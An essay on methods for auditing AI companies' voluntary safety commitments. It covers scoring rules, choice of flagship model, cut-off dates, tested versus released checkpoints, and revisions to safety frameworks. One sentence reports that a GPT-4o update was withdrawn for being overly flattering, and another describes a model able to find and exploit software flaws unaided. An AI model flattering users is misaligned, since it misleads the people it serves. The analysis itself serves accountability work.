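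One of the reporting indicators is very easy to meet for a similar reason. The White House text says companies will publish reports for significant new model releases and report domains of inappropriate use. Fifteen of the 16 companies earned the point for inappropriate uses, but several did so with general rules for customers. The researchers credited OpenAI for its usage policies, Inflection for its terms of service and Palantir for its terms and conditions. Companies normally have such documents whether or not they have released a new model. Accepting them is reasonable if the question is whether users can find out what the company forbids, but they are poor evidence that the company examined a particular model and worked out where people shouldn't use it.

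Weight security shows how testing a promise on the wrong model can make the test meaningless. The promise covers proprietary and unreleased weights, but the researchers applied it to each company's flagship model. For Meta, they looked for security practices relating to its Llama models and relied on the documentation of Llama 3.3 for the reporting indicators. Meta had already published the weights of Llama 3.3, so it had no reason to keep them secret. The promise still applied to Meta's next models during training and to any it decided not to release, so an auditor should ask how Meta protects weights it has not published. Meta's score of zero may still be right, because the researchers found only stated intentions on insider threats and access.

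A company's score on bug bounties depends on how the commitment's wording is read, as well as on the level at which it is tested. Wang and colleagues correctly gave Salesforce no credit for a general bounty programme that didn't specify whether it covered the company's AI systems. However, the White House commitment lets companies either set up a new bounty for systems in scope or add AI systems to an existing programme, and Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators. Google, Meta, Amazon and Adobe had extended existing programmes, so each received one point out of two for what looks like a promise kept in full. Eight of the 16 companies met at least one indicator, so the commitment would score 50% if either option were enough, instead of the reported 34%.

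### Promises that do not apply to a company

An auditor will also find promises that don't apply to a company, such as watermarking for one that makes only text models. Wang and colleagues gave all four watermarking points by default to Anthropic and at least six other companies: Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce. These seven companies' 28 default points are nearly half of the 59 that all 16 companies received on watermarking. A company can also receive a default point on a single indicator. Amazon received the audio point because its Nova models don't produce audio, but earned the image point by watermarking images.

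The default points therefore inflate the average on this commitment, which is 92%. The researchers acknowledge this and report an average of 83.9% for the companies that make image or audio models. Watermarking nevertheless remains the best-scoring commitment.

The researchers also give different reasons for the default. They state that Anthropic makes no audiovisual models, but for Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce they state only that the *flagship* models don't generate audio or images. The White House promise covers any of a company's publicly available systems in scope, so it would apply to a separate image generator even if the company's flagship were text-only. The auditor therefore has to check the company's whole list of products before marking watermarking as inapplicable.

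The fourth watermarking indicator probably applies to text-only companies. Anthropic could help write a standard for identifying AI-generated images even if it doesn't generate images itself, although the words "as appropriate" in the promise give it some room to decline. If the auditor excluded only the three indicators about systems, and searched for work on standards and found none, Anthropic would score 20 out of 27, or 74%. If the auditor found such work, the score would be 21 out of 27, or 78%.

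Palantir's case is harder. The study gives the company a point for each of the three weight-security indicators because, to the researchers' knowledge, it is not a frontier model developer. The study's two averages for weight security, 22.9% and 17%, differ only in whether they count these three points. Excluding Palantir altogether gives a third average of 17.8% (eight points out of 45).

Under the September 2023 scope sentence, which applies to Palantir, a company can have weights to protect even if its models are far from the frontier. The auditor should therefore ask whether Palantir trains generative models at all, since the reason in the table isn't quite the right test. The table doesn't show whether Palantir trains them.

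Other companies in a similar position did not receive the same benefit. Scale AI, which is best known for preparing training data for other developers, got zero on weight security. If the researchers had given it the default points too, the average would have been 14 out of 48, or 29%. Inflection got zero for not adding AI systems to its existing bug bounty programme because, according to the study, it had no existing programme. Palantir itself got zero on all three red-teaming indicators, although it develops no new models to red-team. One could defend those zeros because that commitment's heading mentions systems as well as models, and Palantir sells a system. Even so, the study has no single rule for promises that don't apply.

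### Pass, fail or exclude

An auditor can count an inapplicable promise as kept, count it as broken, or leave it out of the total. The table below compares these options, treating the four watermarking indicators as inapplicable to all three companies and the three weight-security indicators as inapplicable only to Palantir.

| Result | Pass | Fail | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24/30 (80.0%) | 20/30 (66.7%) | 20/26 (76.9%) |
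| Cohere | 13/30 (43.3%) | 9/30 (30.0%) | 9/26 (34.6%) |
| Palantir | 14/30 (46.7%) | 7/30 (23.3%) | 7/23 (30.4%) |
| Weight security, average of 16 companies | 11/48 (22.9%) | 8/48 (16.7%) | 8/45 (17.8%) |

Half of Palantir's 14 points in the study's table are default points for inapplicable promises. These points put Palantir ahead of Cohere. If the auditor instead marks those promises as failed or excludes them, Cohere is ahead, even though neither company's conduct has changed.

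Counting inapplicable indicators as passes helps weak companies most, while counting them as failures hurts strong companies most. Both can change the gaps between companies' scores for reasons unrelated to what the companies did. Let *n* be the number of indicators, *d* the number that don't apply to a company, and *e* the share of the remaining indicators that it meets. Excluding the inapplicable indicators gives a score of *e*. Passing them raises the score by (*d*/*n*) × (1 − *e*), and failing them lowers it by (*d*/*n*) × *e*. With four inapplicable indicators out of 30, passing them adds 3.1 percentage points for Anthropic, which met 77% of the rest, but 8.7 points for Cohere, which met 35%.

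Giving a company a pass on a promise that doesn't apply to it conflicts with the study's own rule for awarding points. The scores are meant to measure what companies have publicly demonstrated, and a default point is not based on any company document. A pass does keep the total at 30 for every company, and it would be correct if the question were whether a company has broken any promise. A company that makes no images does not break a promise to watermark all images, and Wang and colleagues describe such points as awarded "vacuously".

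Giving a company a zero for a promise that doesn't apply to it is harder to defend. Readers would take a zero on watermarking to mean that Anthropic neglected it, when Anthropic had nothing to watermark. A company arguably should sign only what it can carry out, but the White House offered nearly identical promises to everyone. A zero is appropriate when the promise applies and the evidence is missing. IBM and Nvidia, for example, sell security services to clients but don't clearly disclose that they use the same protections when training their own models, so under the study's rule they get zeros on weight security.

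Excluding the promise is usually best, but it has drawbacks. Companies are then scored on different sets of indicators, so 77% of 26 indicators doesn't mean quite the same thing as 77% of 30. A company with a narrow range of products could also get a high score based on very few indicators. Suppose only five of the 30 indicators applied and the company met four of them. Its 80% would equal Anthropic's published score, but changing one judgement would move it by 20 points. The auditor should publish the number of applicable indicators next to each percentage and give no overall score when that number is very small.

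Exclusion also gives companies a reason to claim that awkward promises don't apply to them. The auditor should decide which promises apply from the company's products and activities, before checking whether the company kept them, and should not treat a lack of documents as proof that a promise doesn't apply. Where the facts remain unclear, as with Palantir's models, giving both results is more honest than choosing one. Excluding only the watermarking indicators and counting weight security as failed gives Palantir 7 out of 26, or 27%. Excluding weight security as well gives 30%.

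### A company's role in the supply chain

Promises often don't apply to a given company because the signatories do different work. Some train foundation models, some adapt or host models that others have trained, and some sell products built on them. The introduction to the White House text says that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing AI, but it doesn't assign any promise to a role. Each auditor therefore has to match promises to roles, and two auditors may match them differently.

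Many companies also have more than one role. Microsoft trains its own Phi models and sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Wang and colleagues judged Microsoft's public reporting on the documentation for Phi-4, but credited the company for a bounty programme for its assistant, Copilot, and for a tool that checks images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Azure. Each choice is reasonable, because reports cover models, while bounties and watermarks apply to systems, but the combined score of 22 out of 30 doesn't describe any one model or product. It would be clearer to report Microsoft's results as a developer separately from its results as a distributor. When the indicators are sorted as above, Microsoft met six of the ten on new releases but all five on systems.

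Wang and colleagues recommend targeting future commitments at either individual companies or a layer of the supply chain, and stating clearly which companies belong to that layer. They point to the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, under which Meta and Microsoft have different obligations that reflect the platforms they run. They accept that promises which don't fit a company today could become useful later, but remain sceptical of giving every company the same list.

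Targeting by layer seems the better of the two options, provided that the list of companies can change. A company that only sold applications when it signed may start to train its own models a year later. If its commitment lists only the duties of an application seller, it won't cover the new models. A conditional promise avoids this by requiring any signatory that trains a generative model to protect the weights, and any signatory that offers an image generator to the public to mark its output. The duties then depend on what the company does, and the auditor doesn't need to guess what a general promise means for that kind of company.

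Auditors can apply the same idea to the existing commitments. They can list each company's roles as of the audit's cut-off date and use it to decide which indicators apply. For Nvidia, the list would include training models as well as making chips, so a score of zero on weight security would stand. For a company that only resells another developer's model, the auditor would leave out the three weight-security indicators but still check the company's bug bounty and watermarks.

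## Choosing a flagship model

Ten of the 30 White House indicators concern new model releases, and a large developer may release several models a year. Checking every model takes a lot of work, so auditors usually pick one, called the flagship, to represent the company. The choice can change the score because companies publish far more about some models than others.

### Where the flagship rule comes from

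The rule was first used to measure transparency. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of a model's use.

Bommasani and colleagues had to choose the developers first. The UK's competition regulator had counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organizations, but a few companies controlled most of the market. They wanted companies with influential models that researchers could score again in later years. For variety, they chose ten that included start-ups and technology giants, and developers of both open and closed models. All but AI21 Labs and Hugging Face signed the White House commitments in 2023.

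Choosing the models was harder. OpenAI alone had built at least 13, including GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E 3 and the speech model Whisper. It released Whisper's weights and described the model in detail, but withheld GPT-4's design and training data, citing competition and safety. How much OpenAI disclosed about building its models therefore depended on the model. Bommasani and colleagues scored each developer on its flagship, which they defined as its "most salient and/or capable" foundation model. They chose the flagship using their own judgement, informed by the company's public description of the model.

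Scoring one model per company kept the work manageable. Ten companies and 100 questions required 1,000 judgements, and scoring OpenAI's other 12 models would have added 1,200 more.

The definition's weak point is "and/or", because if a company's most prominent model isn't its most capable one, either could be the flagship. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 85.2% of the time, but the paper gives no agreement rate for the choice of models, so readers can't tell how often two informed people would have picked the same one.

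For most companies the choice was easy in 2023: GPT-4 for OpenAI, Claude 2 for Anthropic, PaLM 2 for Google and Llama 2 for Meta. It was harder for Hugging Face because its flagship, BLOOMZ, came from BigScience, a year-long collaboration that the company had started and led. Stability AI's flagship was the only one of the ten that produced images instead of text. OpenAI released GPT-4V in September 2023, but the researchers had already finished their analysis and kept GPT-4.

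### Who chose the model in later editions

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) let developers choose their own flagship models for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They contacted 19 developers, and the 14 that took part each submitted a report on the model they chose. They told developers to base the choice on a combination of "greatest resource expenditure, most advanced capabilities, and greatest societal impact", but didn't say how to weigh the three factors.

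Some of the nominations were surprising. Microsoft named Phi-2, a small model, although its best-known AI products relied on OpenAI's models. Mistral had released a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023, but named Mistral 7B. Both choices may have been sincere, since a small model that many people download can have a large impact. But the 100 questions had been public since October 2023, so a company could have nominated the model it had documented best. There is no evidence that any company did this, but the procedure had no clear way to prevent it.

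A new flagship also makes a company's results harder to compare with its earlier ones. Hugging Face's entry changed from BLOOMZ to StarCoder, a programming model developed with ServiceNow and others, and its score on the questions about risks rose from 0% to 100%. The partners and the method of collecting evidence changed along with the model, so the rise can't be attributed solely to better disclosure by Hugging Face.

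*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept the guidance but had companies choose their flagship model in consultation with the researchers. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports. The researchers also scored six that had not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and presumably chose those companies' models themselves. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all signed the White House commitments, declined to take part and received no score.

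| Edition | Who chose the flagship | Developers scored | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The researchers | 10 | GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 |
| 2024 | Each company, following guidance | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| 2025 | Seven companies in consultation with the researchers; presumably the researchers for the other six | 13 | o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 |

Some of these names refer to a family of models. Claude 4 included Opus 4 and the cheaper Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.5 included Pro and Flash. An auditor who writes down only the family name can credit a company for a test of one model and a usage policy for another. Amazon's 2025 entry, Nova Premier, is more precise.

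OpenAI's entry for 2025 was o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. At the time, ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default, so the company's most advanced model was probably not the one most people used.

### How Wang and colleagues applied the rule

Wang and colleagues adopted the 2023 definition word for word and applied it as of 31 December 2024. They scored the flagship because the September 2023 commitments refer to each company's "most advanced model" and the July text names several companies' flagships. Their other reason is that many companies build most of their AI products on the flagship or its derivatives.

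The first reason is weaker than it looks, because both White House texts mention these models only as the level a new model has to exceed. A later flagship will usually exceed that level, so the rule tends to select a model in scope, but it can miss others. Suppose a company's best model scores 50 on a capability index when it signs the September text, and the company then releases models that score 55, 60 and 58. If the baseline rises with each more capable release, the models that score 55 and 60 are in scope. An auditor who examines only the flagship at the end of the year would miss the model that scored 55. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

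The second reason is better, because a fault in the flagship can carry over to everything built on it. But to judge how far this applies to a particular company, an auditor needs to know which products run on which model. Wan and colleagues found that how people use flagship models after release is among the things companies disclose least about.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues assign one flagship model to each of the 16 companies. The evidence in their score tables concerns Firefly for Adobe, Nova for Amazon, Claude 3.5 for Anthropic, Llama 3.3 for Meta and Phi-4 for Microsoft. Firefly generates images and Phi-4 is a small language model, so the companies' scores are based on very different kinds of model.

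Microsoft is the hardest case because the model that matters most to its customers may well be one of OpenAI's. An auditor who chose that model would be grading Microsoft on OpenAI's documents. For promises about red-teaming and reporting new models, it makes more sense to choose a model Microsoft trained itself, and Phi-4 is a reasonable choice.

Amazon shows a different problem, because part of its score describes older models that Nova was replacing. Amazon launched Nova in December 2024, only weeks before the cut-off date, so it was too new to have much of a public record. The points for reporting capabilities and limitations come from documents about Nova. But the point for internal red-teaming rests on a statement that mentions Titan, Amazon's older family, and the zero for the range of risks tested cites a document on Titan Text Premier.

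The rule also varies within the study. The written criteria for watermarking refer to "any of their publicly available AI models", while those for reporting capabilities refer to the flagship.

### How the AI Safety Index chooses

For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies. To choose the companies, the institute used a ranking of 11 April 2026 from Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of DeepSeek's continued research. DeepSeek then released V4, too late to be considered in the selection.

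Flagship models matter mainly in two of the index's six domains. One covers how well companies assess the risks of their "current flagship models". The other, on current harms, includes flagship models' results on outside safety benchmarks. The methodology doesn't explain how the institute picked each flagship. For the benchmarks, the people who run them probably made part of the choice, since the institute can only use results for models they have tested.

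The institute's approach suits its purpose because it grades companies, and much of the evidence, such as whistleblowing policies and governance, doesn't depend on the choice of model. But the two domains still supply a third of the overall grade, and to check that third, readers need to know exactly which models the institute chose and why.

### Possible tests for a flagship

"Most salient and/or capable" combines two tests that can disagree, and auditors have several others to choose from.

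To choose the model with the highest capability score, the auditor needs a public index that includes all the candidates, tested under similar conditions. The result depends partly on the weights the index's designers choose. Suppose model A scores 70 on programming and 50 on languages, while model B scores 62 and 60. With equal weights, B wins by 61 to 60. If programming counts double, A wins by 63.3 to 61.3. Developers can also influence the result by tuning a model for a well-known test or submitting a special version, as Meta did in April 2025 when it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the one it had released. This method doesn't work when testers can't get access to a model, or when the candidates do different things, such as writing text and generating images. A gap of a point or so is also a poor reason to ignore the runner-up.

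**Most use.** Choosing the most-used model is best for harms that grow with the number of people affected, such as bias, but outsiders can rarely do this because it requires usage figures that the developers hold. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten developers they studied disclosed significant information about matters such as the number of users. The auditor also has to decide whether to count users or text processed, since a chat model may have the most users while another model, which businesses run automatically, processes the most text. A developer can quickly change the result by making a different model the default. A powerful new model also has few users at first, however dangerous it is.

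An auditor can treat a company's newest release as its flagship. Anyone can apply this test with a list of dated announcements, and it fits the promise to report on significant new releases because it covers the company's most recent behaviour. But the newest model may be a minor one, and a company that expects an audit could time a small, well-documented release to come just before the cut-off date. When a company releases a model in stages, the auditor also has to decide whether to use the date of the announcement, the first limited access or the general release.

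Auditors can choose the model with the **highest price**. Price lists are public and easy to compare, and a company usually charges more for a model that costs more to run. But the company sets the price, and an old model can stay expensive after a better and cheaper one has replaced it. The test works badly for models with open weights, which made up five of the 13 flagships in the 2025 index. Anyone can run such a model, and each business that hosts it sets its own price.

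An auditor can choose the model that the developer itself calls its most capable. The label is a dated public statement that the company can hardly dispute later. However, marketing departments write these labels. Some companies never name a flagship, and others may describe one model as their most intelligent and another as their best for everyday work.

An auditor can ask the developer to nominate its own flagship model. The developer knows things that outsiders don't, such as how much it spent on each model and which one its products use. But this lets the company under audit pick the evidence, and it has an incentive to pick the model it documented best. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking for the nomination before sending out the questions, and by requiring a written reason. This method fails when a company doesn't reply, and in 2025 most of the companies that Wan and colleagues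 contacted sent no report.

None of these tests suits every promise. For red-teaming, the capability test is the best starting point, because the most capable model is usually the first to have a new dangerous ability. For bias, how widely a model is used matters more. For public reports, the newest major release is a sensible sample. The company's label and nomination are useful checks on the auditor's choice, but they shouldn't settle it alone. The auditor should fix and publish the test before anyone reads the companies' documents. Otherwise the auditor may drift towards the model with the most material to score.

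### The line-ups of early October 2026

In early October 2026, Anthropic's flagship candidates included Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google had Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The research company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines several benchmarks. Its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) put Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in joint first place on 7 September, with 53 points each. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). By the end of the month, Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points. An auditor who chose Anthropic's flagship by capability score would therefore have picked a different model at the start of September than at the end.

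Limited access complicates the choice for Google. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reported that access to the model was restricted at first. Google announced it on 30 September, too late for either of those scores. The public was much more likely to be using Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model released on 2 September.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
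| Index score in September | Fable 5.1, then Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Argon came too late |
| Newest of the candidates | Opus 5.5 | Probably GPT-6.1 Sol, going by its version number | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Most use | Requires company data | Requires company data | Probably Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Price would probably rule out Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model the usage test points to. OpenAI's version numbers are a weak guide. A higher number suggests a later release, but Astra and Sol are different lines, and 6.1 isn't necessarily more capable than 6.

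The choice of flagship can greatly affect the score. Suppose a developer meets 15 of the 20 White House indicators that don't concern new releases. It has documented its strongest model thoroughly and meets nine of the ten release indicators for that model, but only four for its most widely used model. With the strongest model as flagship, the developer scores 24 out of 30, or 80%, the same as Anthropic in the study by Wang and colleagues. With the most widely used model, it scores 19, or 63.3%, and falls behind Meta and Amazon.

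When the tests disagree, the auditor can also score the runner-up on the ten release indicators. For 16 companies, this adds at most 160 judgements to the original 480. If both models get the same result, the choice of flagship didn't affect that company's result. Otherwise, the auditor should publish both scores.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so an auditor who chooses that model still has to decide whether to test Fable, Mythos or both. The arrangement predates version 5.1. The Future of Life Institute describes Fable 5 as a safeguarded successor to Anthropic's Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

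Suppose an auditor sends each 5.1 version 100 requests for help with a serious cyberattack. Mythos 5.1 helps with 60 and Fable 5.1 helps with 3. The Mythos result is better evidence of what the underlying model can do, and the Fable result shows how well Fable's safeguards work. An auditor who tests only Fable could conclude that the model is nearly harmless, while one who tests only Mythos could conclude that Anthropic offers the public a dangerous product.

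The choice of model matters more for some commitments than for others. The three indicators on weight security give the same result for Fable and Mythos because the two products share weights, so anyone who stole them would have the model behind both. The indicators on bug bounties can give different results, because a bounty for flaws in Fable doesn't have to cover Mythos.

The ten release indicators are harder, because the auditor must decide whether this is one release or two. Anthropic reported on the previous pair together in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One document is enough for tests of the shared model's abilities. Safeguard tests and lists of appropriate uses should be separate, because a use that is acceptable with Fable's filters may not be acceptable without them.

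GPT-6 Astra poses the reverse problem, because one name covers more than one level of access. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An auditor using an ordinary account may therefore learn little about what those testers can do with the model.

In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by naming a distribution channel as well as a model for questions about how people use the model. For example, they named OpenAI's API (the interface through which programmers use its models) for GPT-4 and Amazon's Bedrock service for Titan Text. Auditors now also need to record who has access and which safeguards apply. Another auditor would know what to test from "Claude Fable 5.1, through Anthropic's public API, with its standard safeguards", but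 "Claude 5.1" could mean either product.

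## Fixing the date and the version

After choosing a model, an auditor has to decide when to judge it. Developers change their models, documents and promises at different times, so a finding that was right in March may no longer be right in June. Depending on the promise, the auditor may need to check a single day, a whole period, or every release.

| Timing of the check | Promises it suits | What counts as a failure |
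|---|---|---|
| One day | Bug bounties, trust and safety teams, membership of a body that shares safety information | The arrangement doesn't exist on that day |
| A period | Security of model weights, watermarking, sharing information | Any lapse during the period |
| Every release | Red-teaming, public reports | A covered release without the test or the report |

A snapshot takes little work and applies the same date to every company. But a company that expects one can open a bug bounty a week beforehand and let it lapse a month later. Snapshots also work badly for promises about releases. Suppose a company releases covered models in February, May, August and November, and reports on all of them except the May model. An auditor who checks only the newest model would give the company full marks on 31 December but a zero on 30 June. Checking every release gives three out of four, which is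 more informative than either snapshot.

If a company releases a model on 20 December and publishes the report on 10 January, an auditor who stops on 31 December will count the report as missing. The auditor can avoid this by allowing a fixed time for publication, say 30 days, and leaving out any release for which that time hasn't run out by the cut-off. With a cut-off of 31 December, the audit would leave out releases made after 1 December.

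### What a cut-off date does to the scores

Wang and colleagues used a snapshot, ignoring information and models that appeared after 31 December 2024. By the time they published their results in 2025, Anthropic had replaced Claude 3.5 with Claude 4. Some delay is unavoidable when researchers have 480 judgements to make and check, but the scores describe only the end of 2024.

The shared date also gave companies different amounts of time. The July 2023 signatories had about 17 months, the September signatories about 15, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, only five. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0%, the September group 44.6%, and Apple scored 13.3%. Two extra months can hardly explain the 24-point gap between the first two groups, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Apple's score doesn't show how much of its shortfall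 came from lack of time and how much from lack of effort.

It is simpler to keep one cut-off date and print the months since signing beside each score than to score every company 15 months after it signed. The second approach would score Apple in October 2025, giving it most of an extra year to learn from what other companies published, and the ranking would mix results from different stages of the industry.

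The start date for evidence also matters. Wang and colleagues' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before any of them signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. This is reasonable for checking whether companies do what they promised, but it can't show that the promise changed anything. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment.

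Bommasani and colleagues based the 2023 Transparency Index on information available on 15 September of that year. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, came out too late to be included. OpenAI had already described GPT-4 as able to process images, so GPT-4V could count as either a new model or a delayed part of GPT-4. If it was a delayed part, the index scored GPT-4 before the public had all of it.

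Bommasani and colleagues also applied the cut-off to companies' objections. Each company had two weeks to contest its scores, using only information that was public by 15 September. Eight of the ten did so, contesting 8.75 scores each on average and gaining 1.25 points. Without this rule, a company could have published a missing document during those two weeks and claimed the point, and its score would then have reflected its reaction to the audit.

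Important releases after the cutoff are still awkward to handle. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 index on 3 June and published in July. Anthropic released Fable 5 in between, so the institute could discuss the model in its introduction but could not include it in the evidence it sent to reviewers. Reopening the evidence for one company would have been unfair to the other eight. An auditor in this position can list the later releases without scoring them.

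### When a release begins

A release can involve at least five dates: the end of testing, the first wide use by the company's own staff, a preview, the general release, and the publication of the report. They don't always come in that order.

OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. If OpenAI had promised testing "before deployment", those tests were too late if staff use counts as deployment, but may have been in time if only public release does. The wording of a promise seldom settles which meaning applies, but the kind of risk can help. A model can't give customers bad answers until they have access to it, but a model that is good at hacking could damage the company's own systems from the first day of internal use. OpenAI acknowledged in the same survey that internal deployment becomes a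 concern in itself once models have strong cyber capabilities.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the choice of date affects the audit of a promise to publish. Google opened an experimental version to the public in late March 2025 and offered developers a paid preview in early April. It published a short model card in mid-April and updated the preview in May and again in early June. In mid-June it declared the model generally available and published a longer technical report. These dates are rounded, but the gaps between them are long enough that a few days make no difference.

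| Start of the clock | Short model card | Longer technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental version, late March | About 3 weeks later | About 12 weeks later |
| Paid preview, early April | Nearly 2 weeks later | More than 10 weeks later |
| General release, mid-June | About 2 months earlier | At about the same time |

The White House promise to report on significant new releases has no deadline, so the auditor has to set one. Assuming that the model was in scope and that the report was due on the day of release, Google was late if the auditor counts from March or April and on time if the auditor counts from June. If the auditor allows 30 days, the short model card was on time from any of these dates, but the longer report was still late counting from March or April. Two auditors who count from the same day could therefore still disagree if one accepts any model card and the other requires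 full safety results.

The first public version, in March, is the better one to count from, because the White House text refers to public releases. A short report should be due then and a fuller one at general release. Google's best argument for June is that an experimental version changes quickly, so a full report on it might be out of date within weeks. But the label alone shouldn't decide the date, because a company could keep a widely used model "experimental" for as long as it liked. The April card also couldn't cover the May and June versions unless Google updated it, so its early publication doesn't show whether Google reported on the model it finally released.

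### The tested model and the released model

A developer may test one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and release another. Thorough safety testing takes time, and engineers often keep training the model during it. They may also change the model in response to the tests, for example by teaching it to refuse a request that it answered during testing. Later they may compress it to make it cheaper to run. Most of these changes are small and some make the model safer, but even a little extra training can weaken a safeguard that worked before.

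In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the released version of their latest flagship model was the same one they had tested in their final round of safety evaluations. Companies could answer yes, or they could answer no and indicate whether their documentation fully described the changes. Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI answered yes. OpenAI added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and then confirmed the results of its automated evaluations on the final one.

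OpenAI's "yes" is defensible if the automated check counts as the final round. But its explanation doesn't mention repeating any human testing, and an auditor who records only the "yes" would miss this omission.

When the institute repeated the question in 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI) answered yes. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had changed the model and described all the changes. Its comment partly contradicts this, since the company wrote that the model card summary did not mention the very minor changes it had made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. The company pointed to a fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework.

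Google's "no" in 2026 and OpenAI's "yes" in 2025 may describe quite similar practices, so counting the answers would be misleading. Google's comment also shows that the result can depend on whether 3.1 is a new model or an update to 3.0, and Google made that decision itself. The companies reported all these answers themselves, and the institute says it can't independently verify their claims.

A better question would ask for the identifiers of the released checkpoint and each tested one, every change between them, and the tests the company repeated. OpenAI provided some of this information in its 2026 answers by stating that outside testers received both early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and the final release candidates. The auditor would still need to know which results came from which version.

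Models also change after release, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after finding that it made the model overly flattering. Tests run before and after the withdrawal were therefore tests of different models. Wan and colleagues' 2025 Transparency Index assesses whether developers publish a change log and a protocol for naming and retiring versions. Where a company has neither, the auditor should at least record the date of each test and save a copy of the documentation, since companies often remove old documents from their websites.

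### When a company rewrites its promise

A promise can have versions too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026, according to the company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

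An auditor working in June 2026 could apply the original promise, the text in force when the company acted, or the latest text. Suppose a developer trained a model without adequate safeguards in January, then rewrote its promise in February to allow this. The training complied with the latest text but broke the promise in force at the time. If the developer had trained the model in March instead, it would have broken only the original promise.

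The text in force at the time is the fairest standard for judging conduct. Companies published these frameworks as documents they would revise, and holding them to the first version forever would discourage them from publishing anything ambitious. But under this standard, a company can escape a promise by rewriting it just before it becomes inconvenient. The auditor should therefore report revisions separately, with the date of each change and of the next major release. If a model's development spans two versions of a framework, the auditor should judge each step by the version in force on that date.

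A company can't rewrite some of its promises. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that the White House commitments survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. The companies that signed in Seoul also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. A new framework doesn't cancel that promise, although a company sets its own thresholds and can weaken the promise by raising them.

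*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026) reports on the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

For that index, the institute gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Seven experts then used this evidence to grade the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. None of the indicators is specifically about revisions, so the index has no score for how far each company weakened its pledges. The conclusion about weakened pledges is instead the experts' informed judgment from reading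 the frameworks, and the detailed findings attribute several of these criticisms to a single reviewer.

Anthropic still received the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, because the grade compares what the frameworks contain now, and Anthropic's remained the most detailed. Such a grade can't show what a company has removed. Revisions can also strengthen one part of a framework and weaken another. Google DeepMind, for example, added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment but, in one reviewer's judgement, effectively dropped its earlier commitment to pause. The auditor therefore has to compare the old and new versions clause by clause.

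When a promise depends on competitors, the auditor also has to fix the date on which to compare the developers. To check whether Anthropic should have paused, an auditor would need to know whether it had a significant lead at the time. The answer can change within weeks, as it did on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026.

### Comparing scores over time

The Transparency Index has produced three averages, which rose sharply and then fell sharply. This pattern may not reflect changes in transparency alone, because almost everything else behind the averages also changed, including the flagship models and who chose them.

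| Edition | Average out of 100 | Companies | Questions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Public information collected by the researchers |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies, which could include new information |
| 2025 | 40 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers collected information on six |

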